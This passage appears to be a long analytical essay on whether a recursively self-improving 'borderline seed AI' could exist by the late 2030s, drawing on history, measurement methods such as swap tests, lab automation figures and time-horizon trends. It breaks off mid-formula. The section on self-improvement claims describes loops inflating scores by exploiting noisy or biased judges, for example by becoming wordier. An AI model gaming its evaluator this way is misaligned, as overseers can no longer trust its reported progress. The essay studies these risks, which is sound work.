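# Could a borderline seed AI exist by the late 2030s?

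## What a seed AI is and what would make one borderline

A seed AI is an AI system that can change its own design to become better at making further changes of that kind. This process, called recursive self-improvement, might speed up AI research a great deal, or it might stall after a round or two. A borderline seed AI would improve its own ability to improve, but only for a while or only with human help, which makes it a more modest target than a full seed AI.

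### From the ultraintelligent machine to the seed

The argument behind seed AI predates the term. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". His argument starts from a machine that already outperforms everyone, and he thought building it would take a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both.

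In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) proposed starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard, scaling it up to that of a baby, educating it, teaching it how it was built, and then asking it to design a larger and far more economical machine. He suspected that clever programming might not be enough and that the hardware might need some of the brain's structure, with random-looking networks and a lot of parallel processing. Proponents of neuromorphic chips, which are modelled on the brain, have a similar hunch today. Good guessed that his plan would be carried out in 1978. He acknowledged that he might be wrong and that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought this was unlikely.

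The mathematician John von Neumann described a related threshold for automata that build other automata. The process degenerates below some critical size, but above it each automaton can build others more complex than itself. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015), presents von Neumann's passage alongside Good's.

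The name "seed AI" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI and its risks. In *Re: seed AI*, a mailing-list post dated 26 November, Yudkowsky (1999) stood by his claim to have invented the term and said he had published it more than eight months earlier. He defined a seed AI as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. Another member of the list, Rob Harris, immediately asked what "understand" could mean for a program. That question is still open, and it is much harder to check whether a system understands its own code than whether it edits it.

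Three years later, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) gave a fuller account, describing an AI "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". Yudkowsky stressed that a seed AI needs a fair amount of intelligence before it can usefully improve itself, so developers can't avoid the work of building that intelligence by starting with a simple program and letting it run. He expected human programmers to make nearly all of the improvements in the early stages.

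The most useful distinction in that paper is between an improver and what Yudkowsky calls a content base. Human culture, a content base, has grown at an accelerating pace because knowledge makes more knowledge easier to acquire, but the improver, the human brain, has stayed roughly constant. Yudkowsky calls this weak self-improvement. In strong self-improvement, the changes feed back into the improver. He did not claim that strong self-improvement must lead to runaway growth. If the AI is responsible for only a few small components of itself, a better AI may improve those components again, but the second improvement may be too small to enable a third.

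### The Gödel machine

The strictest formal version of a self-improving system comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss institute IDSIA. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program with two parts that run side by side. One part acts in the world, using any ordinary learning method. The other searches for a proof that running a particular rewrite of the program's code now gives higher utility than leaving the code as it is. The search starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's initial code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and the utility function, a formula for expected future reward that also accounts for computing time. Once the machine finds such a proof, it runs the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

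A Gödel machine would rewrite its code only if it could prove that doing so was better than keeping the current code and continuing to search for a better rewrite. The proof would cover all future utility, including the rewrite's effect on later rewrites, so the machine would not need a separate check on whether the rewrite had made it better at improving itself.

Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove, so even a machine with unlimited computing power must skip some useful changes because it cannot prove they are useful. A realistic machine faces a much more restrictive limit, since it must also skip every change whose proof it cannot find with the time and memory it has.

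Schmidhuber's search method tries out proof-writing programs and gives each one a share of time that matches its prior probability, which falls exponentially with the program's length. The total time is roughly the running time of the right program divided by its probability. With ten equally likely instructions, a program twenty instructions long has a probability of 1 in 10^20, so the search could take on the order of 10^20 times as long as running the program itself. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem for the search treats that factor as a constant because it does not grow with the difficulty of the problem. As Schmidhuber points out, the machine could rewrite its searcher to shrink the factor, but the unimproved searcher would have to find the first such rewrite.

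Some proofs would be easy. Schmidhuber gives the example of doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher, which is almost certainly worth the moment it takes. But engineers find out whether a new training method produces a better neural network by training the network and testing it. Schmidhuber replies that axioms of probability can handle uncertainty and that humans face the same limits of proof. Both points are right, but humans do not wait for a proof before they act. Yampolskiy judges the approach theoretically optimal but computationally infeasible in practice. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) found that builders of actual systems have given up formal proof in favour of empirical tests, and that no deployed system has convincingly improved its own ability to improve.

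### Five claims that sound alike

Tests are weaker than proofs, and their results are easy to overinterpret. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) separates five claims that researchers tend to conflate when they call a system self-improving.

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Better product | The final system beats the first one | A test on tasks that played no part in choosing the changes, with a grader that does not share the errors of the loop's own judge |
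| Accumulation | Gains build up from round to round | The same kind of test after each round |
| Repeatability | The whole loop works again from the same start | Two or more independent reruns, each with that kind of test |
| Improver gain | A later improver produces better successors than an earlier one | A swap test |
| Compounding | The improver gains themselves grow | Repeated swap tests over a stated stretch, with the total cost |

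Even the first claim takes care to establish. A loop might score its starting system and 99 proposed changes on one noisy test, keeping any change that beats the best score so far. Chen and colleagues calculate that even if none of the changes has any real effect, the loop will accept about four of them on average, and the reported score will rise by about 2.5 standard deviations of the test's noise. The calculation assumes independent, normally distributed errors, so real loops will differ. Retesting on fresh tasks removes this false gain, but it doesn't correct for a biased grader. If the judge inside the loop and the final grader both score long answers higher, the system can gain points just by becoming wordier.

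A system can meet some of the five claims without meeting the others. A program that tunes a chess engine every night could deliver a better engine, with gains that build up and recur on every rerun, while the tuning program, which is the improver, never changes. An improver might also get better even though the system's scores have stopped rising. Only improver gain and compounding help distinguish a seed AI from ordinary automated engineering.

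### The swap test

To measure improver gain, an experimenter gives the earlier and later improvers the same starting system and budget, then compares the successors they produce.

A self-improvement loop can produce smaller gains each round even while its improver gets better, because the remaining task gets harder. Suppose a system starts at 40 points out of 100, and its first improver, A, uses 500 hours of computing to raise the score to 46. Several rounds later the system is at 70, and its current improver, B, uses another 500 hours to raise it to 73. The gain per round has halved, from 6 points to 3. But if B can raise the original 40-point system to 49 in 500 hours, it adds 9 points where A added 6, so the improver gain is 3 points.

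The record can also mislead in the other direction. Chen and colleagues describe two systems that both score zero, but the second is easier to improve, so any improver adds 0.1 to the first and 0.8 to the second. If the early improver worked on the first system and the late one on the second, the late improver would seem better by 0.7, even though the whole difference came from the systems. The test therefore needs identical starting systems, not just systems with equal scores. Collecting more data from the same run does not help, because the system and its improver change together and their effects can't be separated.

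Many researchers instead compare a copy of the loop that can change its improver with one that cannot. This shows whether letting the improver change improves results over a whole run, but it does not isolate the improver's effect, because the two copies soon work on different systems. Of 26 studies that claimed a better improver, only four ran a matched swap test.

The test assumes that the improver is separate from the system it improves. If one neural network does both jobs, the natural workaround is to give the old and new networks the same third system to improve. The test must also specify how the budget is measured. An improver that runs twice as fast as the old one but has no better ideas will outperform it if the budget is a number of hours, but will only match it if the budget is a number of proposed changes.

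Detecting compounding takes a series of swap tests. Suppose four successive improvers each work on the same 40-point system. If they add 6, 9, 10 and 10 points, the improver gains are 3, 1 and 0, so they have faded out. If they add 6, 9, 13 and 19 points, the gains are 3, 4 and 6, so they are compounding, at least over that stretch.

### What "borderline" means here

From here on, a borderline seed AI means a system with a measurable improver gain whose gains fade out or still depend on people at some steps. The loop with gains of 3, 1 and 0 qualifies. So does a loop with growing gains in which people must still set the goals, repair the tests or approve the changes. The chess tuner does not qualify, because its improver never changes.

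Drawing the line at improver gain lets an experiment settle which side a system falls on, but other people draw it elsewhere. The entry on LessWrong, an online forum about AI and rationality, reserves "seed AI" for a general intelligence that rewrites its own code "without human intervention", which rules out any system with a person in the loop. Yampolskiy requires a truly recursive system to escape diminishing returns, unlike an optimizing compiler applied to its own code, which might gain 20% the first time, 3% the second and soon nothing. The 1999 definition is looser and might admit a system that understands and rewrites its code without getting any better at doing so.

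Yudkowsky described stages in the development of a seed AI. At one stage, the AI can identify many small improvements, but only its programmers can open up new kinds of improvement. At the next, the AI's own changes sometimes open up new kinds too. On a parallel scale, the programmers drive almost all progress at one stage, and at the next the AI makes the same kinds of improvement as they do, but less well. A borderline system falls somewhere in these stages, before the point where progress could continue without programmers.

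The definition doesn't specify the range of tasks, which strongly affects when a system would meet it. An improver gain on one family of coding puzzles is a much smaller achievement than one across the ordinary work of AI research. If a narrow enough range counted, the date would be close to the present, so any forecast has to specify which tasks it covers.

### The dates, and what a date assumes

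The late 2030s, meaning 2036 to 2039, are about ten to thirteen years from December 2026. An argument that works for a twenty-year horizon, which reaches 2046, may not work for 2038. Good guessed 1978, sixteen years ahead, and was wrong, though he had thought about the problem harder than almost anyone. One miss does not prove much about forecasts in general, but it is a reason to ask what a predicted date is based on.

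Predicting a date for a seed AI requires at least four assumptions. If each had an 80% chance of holding and they were independent, the chance that all four hold would be about 41%. They are surely not independent, but a case can still be weak overall even when every step seems strong.

The first is sufficient research ability. The system has to find changes worth making to an AI, and Yudkowsky warned that self-improvement yields little until there is some intelligence to do the improving.

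The gains also have to sustain themselves. The philosopher David Chalmers, as Yampolskiy summarises him, argued that if each AI can build a slightly better one, enough generations lead to superintelligence. The argument assumes that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design the next AI. A full seed AI needs something like that to be true, and researchers use growth models to work out when it would be. A borderline seed AI needs only a gain large enough to measure before it fades.

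An improver with good ideas also needs enough computation to try them, which may mean training models. Proving that an idea worked takes more computation, since a swap test repeats part of the work and a credible one repeats it several times.

Finally, developers must be willing to build such a system, and governments must permit it. A laboratory with everything else in place might hold back because the risk looks too high or the law forbids it. If it went ahead but never published a swap test, a borderline seed AI might exist for some time before anyone outside the laboratory could tell.

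## The case that today's methods will be enough

Many people at the leading AI companies expect language models on conventional chips to lead to a seed AI, or something close to one, well before the late 2030s. They point to how much of the work of building a model AI can already do. AI models write most of the code at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They can also run experiments towards a goal that someone else has set, and they are starting to choose experiments themselves. If they learn to choose well, the only remaining step is for a model to train its own successor, which on this view requires no new kind of algorithm or chip.

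A borderline seed AI is an easier target still, since a model could qualify without ever picking a research direction.

### Writing the code

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its production software. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

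Anthropic concedes that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. Claude Code's success rates are more informative. On the most open-ended tasks, it succeeded in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. However, another copy of Claude judged the sessions and counted one as a success if the agent clearly finished the job without needing correction. Users can't correct a bug they haven't noticed, so the measure may miss some of the worst mistakes.

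Some of this work is directly relevant to making the next model. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. In about two hours, Claude tested settings one at a time, found the debugging flag that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that the same work would take a person two to three days.

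Code now arrives faster than people can review it. Anthropic has added an automated Claude reviewer, and a retrospective test suggested it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website.

### Running the experiments

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model the same code for training a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

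This comes close to a swap test. Anthropic gave an earlier and a later model the same third system to improve, and the later one did far better. But the essay doesn't state whether both had the same budget, and faster training code makes the next model cheaper to train without making it a better improver. A bigger problem is that people did much of the work that led from Opus 4 to Mythos Preview, so the test can't show how much of the improvement came from Claude. Anthropic adds that the multiple depends on how much the starting code can be improved, and warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training runs.

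OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. Until June, agents had worked fewer hours than people. Each active experimenter was also running more experiments in August than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. But the company's supply of computation grew a lot over the same period, so agents may account for only part of the increase in experiments.

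### Choosing the experiments

In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between how well the weak supervisor does alone and how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97%. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computation, or a little over $22 an hour.

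The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. A clear score makes choosing experiments much easier, because an agent can try many ideas and keep whatever raises it. The result also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic deploys.

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that self-improvement works best where the check on it is strongest. They rank formal proof checkers highest and a model's opinion of its own work lowest. They divide setting research directions into two problems, finding out whether an idea worked and deciding which ideas are worth checking. Better checks would help with the first but not the second.

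Anthropic tried to measure that kind of judgement. It found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken a detour. It then showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time for Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

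These were moments when the researcher was known to have chosen badly. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the models won only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is still evidence of progress, but it doesn't show that Claude has better research judgement than the people it works with.

Anthropic replies that judgement may matter less than it seems. Breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, come years apart. In between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which is work that Claude does well. If people only set directions, which is a small part of the job, each could steer far more research than before.

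That seems right, but Anthropic also says that it implies "compounding acceleration", which is a stronger claim. Suppose that setting directions makes up 5% of the original work and AI does the other 95% instantly. Research would then go 20 times faster and stay at that speed until AI took over some of the last 5%. This limit is known as Amdahl's law, which Anthropic cites when it describes code review as a bottleneck. Such a one-time jump would transform the industry, but it would not be compounding acceleration.

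### How much of the work AI does now

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced the R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI. Epoch has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks, each rated from 0 to 5 for automation. At level 3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At level 5, it would identify a problem, then develop, test and deploy a solution with nobody involved.

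According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above. None of the work was at level 5. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting figure as 1% in March, which barely changes the size of the increase.

The rise from 1% to 26% in about half a year might reflect explosive progress, but a measure with a cut-off can also jump when ability has grown only modestly. If many tasks sit just below level 4, a slightly better model moves many of them past the cut-off at once. Anthropic also used its own models to rate the work from internal messages and documents. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable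 to its employees'. Until those evaluators publish something, readers have to take the figure largely on trust.

OpenAI announced in the same month that it had built an automated research intern, again by its own measurements. OpenAI uses "intern" to mean a system that can do clearly specified research under human direction, including some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would also work under human supervision.

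The intern still needs a lot of help. People intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and OpenAI's definition includes longer tasks. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. OpenAI could easily miss its 2028 target, but it could reach the target seven years late and still do so before 2036.

### Whether research has sped up

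If AI does so much of the work, research should be moving faster. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with no AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

Surveys like this are weak evidence in either direction. METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, reviewed an earlier staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February 2026 risk report. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and question framing. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the chance that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it, as a borderline seed AI might.

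Kwa (2026), who works at METR, started from the eightfold rise in merged code and assumed that each line was as good and as concise as one written before 2025. Under that assumption, every economic model he tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled an Anthropic researcher's effective output. Kwa stresses that this is his own opinion, that colleagues disagree, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

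The gain in output depends heavily on the assumption about quality. Economists often model output as code^a × other work^(1−a), where *a* is the weight of coding in the job. If coding has a weight of one half and other work stays the same, eight times the code multiplies output by √8, or about 2.8. If half of the new lines are padding, useful code only quadruples and output doubles. If coding also has a weight of only one third, output is multiplied by about 1.6.

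Anthropic sets a more demanding criterion in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. It looks for a sustained doubling in the speed of research that it can attribute to AI. The card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, reports no such doubling. This doesn't necessarily contradict Kwa. Researchers who produce twice as much may still have to wait for chips to run their experiments, so research as a whole can speed up less than they do. For a seed AI, the speed of research matters more than any one researcher's output, and AI's effect on that speed is still fairly small.

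### Training a successor

No laboratory has reported a model that trained an equally capable successor on its own, and Anthropic says it has not reached that point. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer describes a small demonstration in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (November 2026). As an ordinary user, he asked an AI to train the largest language model it could from scratch, and it did so after a single prompt with almost no detail. When he asked it to improve the resulting small model, it tried and evaluated a range of changes, with some success.

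The new model was far weaker than the one that had built it. Conitzer attributes this partly to scale, since an ordinary user gets very little computation, while AI companies have far more, as well as better internal models. He also suggests that a few good algorithmic ideas might let an AI train something more powerful than itself. His experiment shows that an AI can carry out the steps of training a model, but it provides little evidence on whether an AI could find those ideas.

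Conitzer acknowledges that companies hoping to sell shares at very high prices have a reason to exaggerate, but he doubts that hype explains everything, because few companies would choose to advertise how much damage their product could do. The published research can't settle the matter. Chen, Wang and Qu found that people still audited the results in nearly all of the work they surveyed, but they note that outsiders see only what the laboratories choose to publish.

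### Time horizons

To get from current abilities to a date, supporters of this view usually rely on METR's time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs each model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve on which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer:

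p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs for the task, and *b* sets how steeply the curve falls. The 50% time horizon, *h*, is the value of *t* at which the chance is one half. If *b* were 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks. The horizon measures task difficulty in human time, and the model itself may finish much faster.

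| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude Opus 3 | March 2024 | about 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | early 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

Most of the values up to Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), and a correction in March lowered the recent ones by up to 20%. Anthropic gives a higher figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about an hour and a half. It puts the doubling time at roughly four months, down from seven in the earlier trend. If the trend holds, it expects that in 2027 models will manage tasks that take a person weeks.

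METR says its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Each measurement estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. That requires failures as well as successes, and the suite has too few very long tasks to produce enough failures. One extra success on the longest tasks can therefore move the estimate by hours. Adding longer tasks would solve this, but skilled people have to spend days on each one to establish how long it takes.

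The date when AI could usefully automate research depends little on exactly how fast its time horizon grows. Suppose a useful automated researcher needs a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a working year. Starting from 16 hours in spring 2026, that takes seven doublings. The horizon would reach 2,000 hours in 2028 if each doubling takes four months, in 2030 if it takes seven months, and in 2033 if it takes a year. Even if progress slowed to a third of its recent pace, the horizon would reach a working year before 2036.

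The calculation assumes that the trend continues far beyond the range METR can measure, and that success on software tasks with clear answers carries over to research, where often nobody knows what a good answer looks like. Anthropic acknowledges that the curve may flatten, either because energy and chips run short or because good judgement turns out to need a new idea. It considers this unlikely because no ability it can measure has levelled off so far.

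### Why ordinary chips would do

This view also requires enough computation, which its supporters expect to get without changing the kind of chip. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, breaks the growth into three factors. Conventional hardware delivers about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar each year, and spending on it has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Algorithmic progress cuts the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance by a factor of 3 each year. The product is 11.25, which the report rounds down to 10, so developers in effect have ten times as much computation each year as the year before.

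Spending can't keep growing that fast until the late 2030s. Ten years at 2.5 times a year would multiply it by more than 9,000, which is more than the world economy could supply. But Genewein and colleagues calculate that even if spending stopped growing, better chips and algorithms would still cut the cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

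Neuromorphic chips would be a bonus. If costs fall fourfold each year with conventional methods, they fall tenfold in about 20 months, so a neuromorphic chip that was ten times cheaper to use would make a given amount of computation affordable about 20 months sooner.

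## The case that a new algorithm is needed

Cheaper computation only helps if the method that uses it can produce a seed AI. Some researchers expect language models to stop improving before they can do research on their own, however much computation they get. On this view, a seed AI requires a different way of learning, which nobody has found yet.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, makes this case in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). ("Foom" is slang for a very fast rise to superintelligence.) He expects that language models will never be able to found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help, whatever tools or extra training developers give them. People can do this, so some algorithm can, and he concludes that language models are the wrong kind of algorithm.

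Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, also thinks language models won't lead to human-level intelligence. He wants machines to learn how the physical world behaves, largely from video and other sensory data, so they can predict the results of their actions and plan.

### The cortex as an existence proof

Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, which has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. He believes the cortex is more or less a single learning algorithm that starts out random, and that it accounts for most of human intelligence. Researchers have proposed dozens of conflicting theories of what the layers do. A correct and complete theory would let someone write a simulation that could see, reason and invent new sciences. Nobody has such a simulation, so Byrnes infers that at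 least one very powerful learning algorithm is still undiscovered.

He expects the algorithm to be fairly simple. The instructions for building a brain must fit in the genome, which is small, and not much evolution separates humans from chimpanzees. People with the same brain design later invented farming, science and computers, which had little to do with life on the African savannah, so the design looks more like a general method than a large collection of special tricks.

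The brain proves that human-level intelligence is possible, but it is much weaker evidence about when anyone will reproduce it, because a short algorithm can still be very hard to find. Byrnes makes this point himself when he answers the objection that someone would have found the algorithm by now. The Riemann hypothesis is a famous unsolved problem in mathematics with a $1 million prize, and its proof may turn out to be elegant, yet nobody has found it. That is a fair answer, but it also means that the algorithm's simplicity is no reason to expect it soon.

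### Hardware ahead of algorithms

If the missing piece is a new algorithm, existing computers might already be powerful enough to run it. The pseudonymous writer lsusr argued for this in *We are in an Algorithmic Overhang, Part 2* (2021), which considers four possible obstacles to superintelligence: data, hardware, the difficulty of writing the software, and theory.

lsusr rules out data because the internet holds more of it than a human genome and one person's life experience combined. Software goes next, on the guess that the brain's core learning algorithm would fit in a handful of scientific papers. lsusr calls this gut instinct and adds that if it is wrong, nobody will build a superintelligence by 2121. Hardware isn't the limit either, according to lsusr, because more of it would not bring existing algorithms to human level. That leaves theory, since nobody knows how mammalian brains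 work.

The step about hardware doesn't follow, because a good algorithm might need more chips than anyone has, even if more chips can't fix a bad one. lsusr puts the chance that a startup could build a superintelligence on off-the-shelf hardware at only "more than 50%". In a footnote, lsusr considers whether brain-like algorithms might run badly on conventional computers, and judges this unlikely to be the obstacle because a universal computer can run any algorithm. That is true, but the algorithm might not run at a useful speed or an affordable price.

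Byrnes goes further than lsusr, guessing that a single gaming graphics card could both train and run an AI with human-level ability and speed, using a thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4. If he is right, neuromorphic chips would make little difference to when such an AI arrives. But *Foom & Doom 1* does not defend the guess, and one reader replied that graphics cards are poor at passing signals across a huge number of long-range connections, which is what the brain does best.

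### From first success to superhuman ability

Byrnes's most unusual prediction is that once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take between 0 and 30 person-years of research. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, allows millions of person-years for the same stretch. In calendar time, Byrnes expects it to take two years at most.

Byrnes bases this on a difference in how the systems learn. Language models learn mainly by imitating human text, which makes them useful quickly but may limit them to roughly what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work its way up to human understanding, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned Go by playing against itself. Getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled player took a lot of work, but getting it from there to far beyond any human took little more. Byrnes thinks that a system able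 to reach human understanding could surpass it in the same way.

This would leave very little time for a borderline seed AI. The new system would be no help with research until it was almost finished, and soon afterwards it would be better at research than everyone. It wouldn't need to improve itself to get there. Byrnes accepts that it could improve itself along the way, but he thinks this would only shorten an already short period.

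Byrnes tends to say the discovery itself will take "probably 5 to 25 years", which from mid-2025 means 2030 to 2050. If every moment in that range were equally likely, the chance of success by the end of 2039 would be a little under half. Byrnes doesn't claim that much precision, and says nobody knows. He notes that language models went from not existing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, and that deep learning was a backwater as recently as 2012. Those examples show that a field can take off within a few years, but someone in 1990 could have made the same argument about a discovery that still hasn't been made.

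### What the replies dispute

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, accepts that a new method might appear but doubts that it would arrive so suddenly. He expects a weaker version first, which would need far more computation than the finished one. He thinks that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone will use a large cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research. That system might well be a borderline seed AI. He also argues that developers would combine the new method with language models, which would make the change more gradual.

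Greenblatt doesn't think a simple core means quick progress, either. He says the core of a modern language model would fit in a 30-page guide, yet getting this far took many years of research. He also reads the Go example differently, estimating that going from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one took something like 30 to 300 times more computation, which is a lot if the starting system already fills a data centre.

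Another reader suggests that the brain might depend on about 20 separate innovations. Evolution works in small steps, so each one was probably useful on its own, and researchers might need years to find each one. Byrnes replies that a partial version of the brain's algorithm would do nothing that language models can't already do, so it wouldn't seem impressive until it was nearly complete. A third reader supports him by comparing it to a steam engine, which inventors developed through a series of cruder machines that worked. Someone who copies a modern engine piece by piece, however, may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place.

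Other readers question whether the brain uses an algorithm that AI lacks. The brain can't use backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, in its usual form, so its algorithm could be one that researchers already know, in a form they wouldn't recognise. One reader cites Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and AI, for the view that AI models have already "cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The reader also notes that several alternatives to the Transformer match its performance without clearly beating it, which suggests that scale matters more than design. Someone else replied that all these designs might instead share the same flaw.

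A reader who has modelled the deeper parts of the brain takes a position in between. In his view, the cortex seems to do roughly what a Transformer does, but language models have nothing like the regions beneath it. If so, developers could keep the language model but would need to add parts to it. Choosing between these views would take a good theory of the cortex, and all sides agree that there isn't one yet.

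### What language models have done since

Byrnes still held his view in July 2026, when he published *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*. He wrote in the discussion below it that people can do a kind of "figuring things out", especially over long periods, that language models can't do, "not now and not ever". He states this as an opinion and admits he finds it hard to turn into concrete predictions. His claim is therefore difficult to refute, and the continued absence of some ability does little to confirm it.

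In the essay, Byrnes argues that a language model gets most of its ability from the first stage of training, when it learns to imitate text. The second stage is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when an automatic check confirms its answer. In a made-up example, imitation raises the chance of completing a task from practically nothing to 0.1%, and reinforcement learning raises it from there to 90%. Imitation therefore contributes 322 bits, where each bit is a doubling of the chance, and reinforcement learning contributes about 10.

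Byrnes cites experiments by Yue and colleagues (2025), who found that models without the second stage could usually solve the same problems within about a thousand tries. Liu and colleagues (2025) reported problems that such models never solved. Byrnes isn't convinced that this shows a new ability. Suppose a problem takes 20 correct steps and the first stage gives a model a 10% chance of getting each one right. The chance of a full solution is then 1 in 10^20, so the model will never succeed in practice. If reinforcement learning raises the chance per step to 95%, the model will solve the problem about 36% of the time, although it could already take each step some of the time. Byrnes cautions that these experiments used older, open models.

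Several readers objected that the number of bits is a poor measure of importance. A model uses bits to store what a particular bakery sells, but knowing when to abandon a failing approach matters far more. Whether a system could serve as a seed AI depends almost entirely on whether it solves a research problem once in three attempts or once in 10^20.

Recent results in mathematics are a better test, because they go beyond what people had already written down. Byrnes discusses an AI-generated result on the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a finite set in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He accepts that the result is new, but says mathematicians can follow it using concepts they already have. He contrasts this with how mathematicians built number theory over two centuries from almost nothing into a deep and connected field. AlphaZero did something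 comparable for Go in a few days, and he sees no sign that language models have done so in any domain.

This standard is very high, since hardly any human researchers build a new field either. A system could improve AI training substantially by combining known ideas, which is how Anthropic describes most of its research. Byrnes himself expects language models to do best at tasks like debugging software, where they have both human examples to imitate and results a computer can check. Much of the engineering behind AI also has human examples and checkable results.

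So even if Byrnes is right about language models, a borderline seed AI could still come from one, with people supplying the new concepts. The results from 2026 are evidence against the idea that language models can only repeat what people know, but they don't show whether a model could invent the method that replaces language models.

### Measuring algorithmic progress

If AI needs a new method, it matters how often new methods appear. Studies of algorithmic progress seem to offer some evidence, but their estimates vary enormously.

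Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues analyzed more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on how well language models predict text (*Algorithmic progress in language models*, 2024). They found that the computation needed for a given score halved about every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year. Their 90% interval for the halving time is 2 to 22 months, or a factor of 64 to about 1.5 a year. The familiar figure of "3 times a year" is therefore very uncertain, and it doesn't cover progress on tasks such as coding and mathematics.

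Newer studies use such tasks, but most tests stop being useful within a few years, once models score close to full marks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale:

score = σ(α(C − D))

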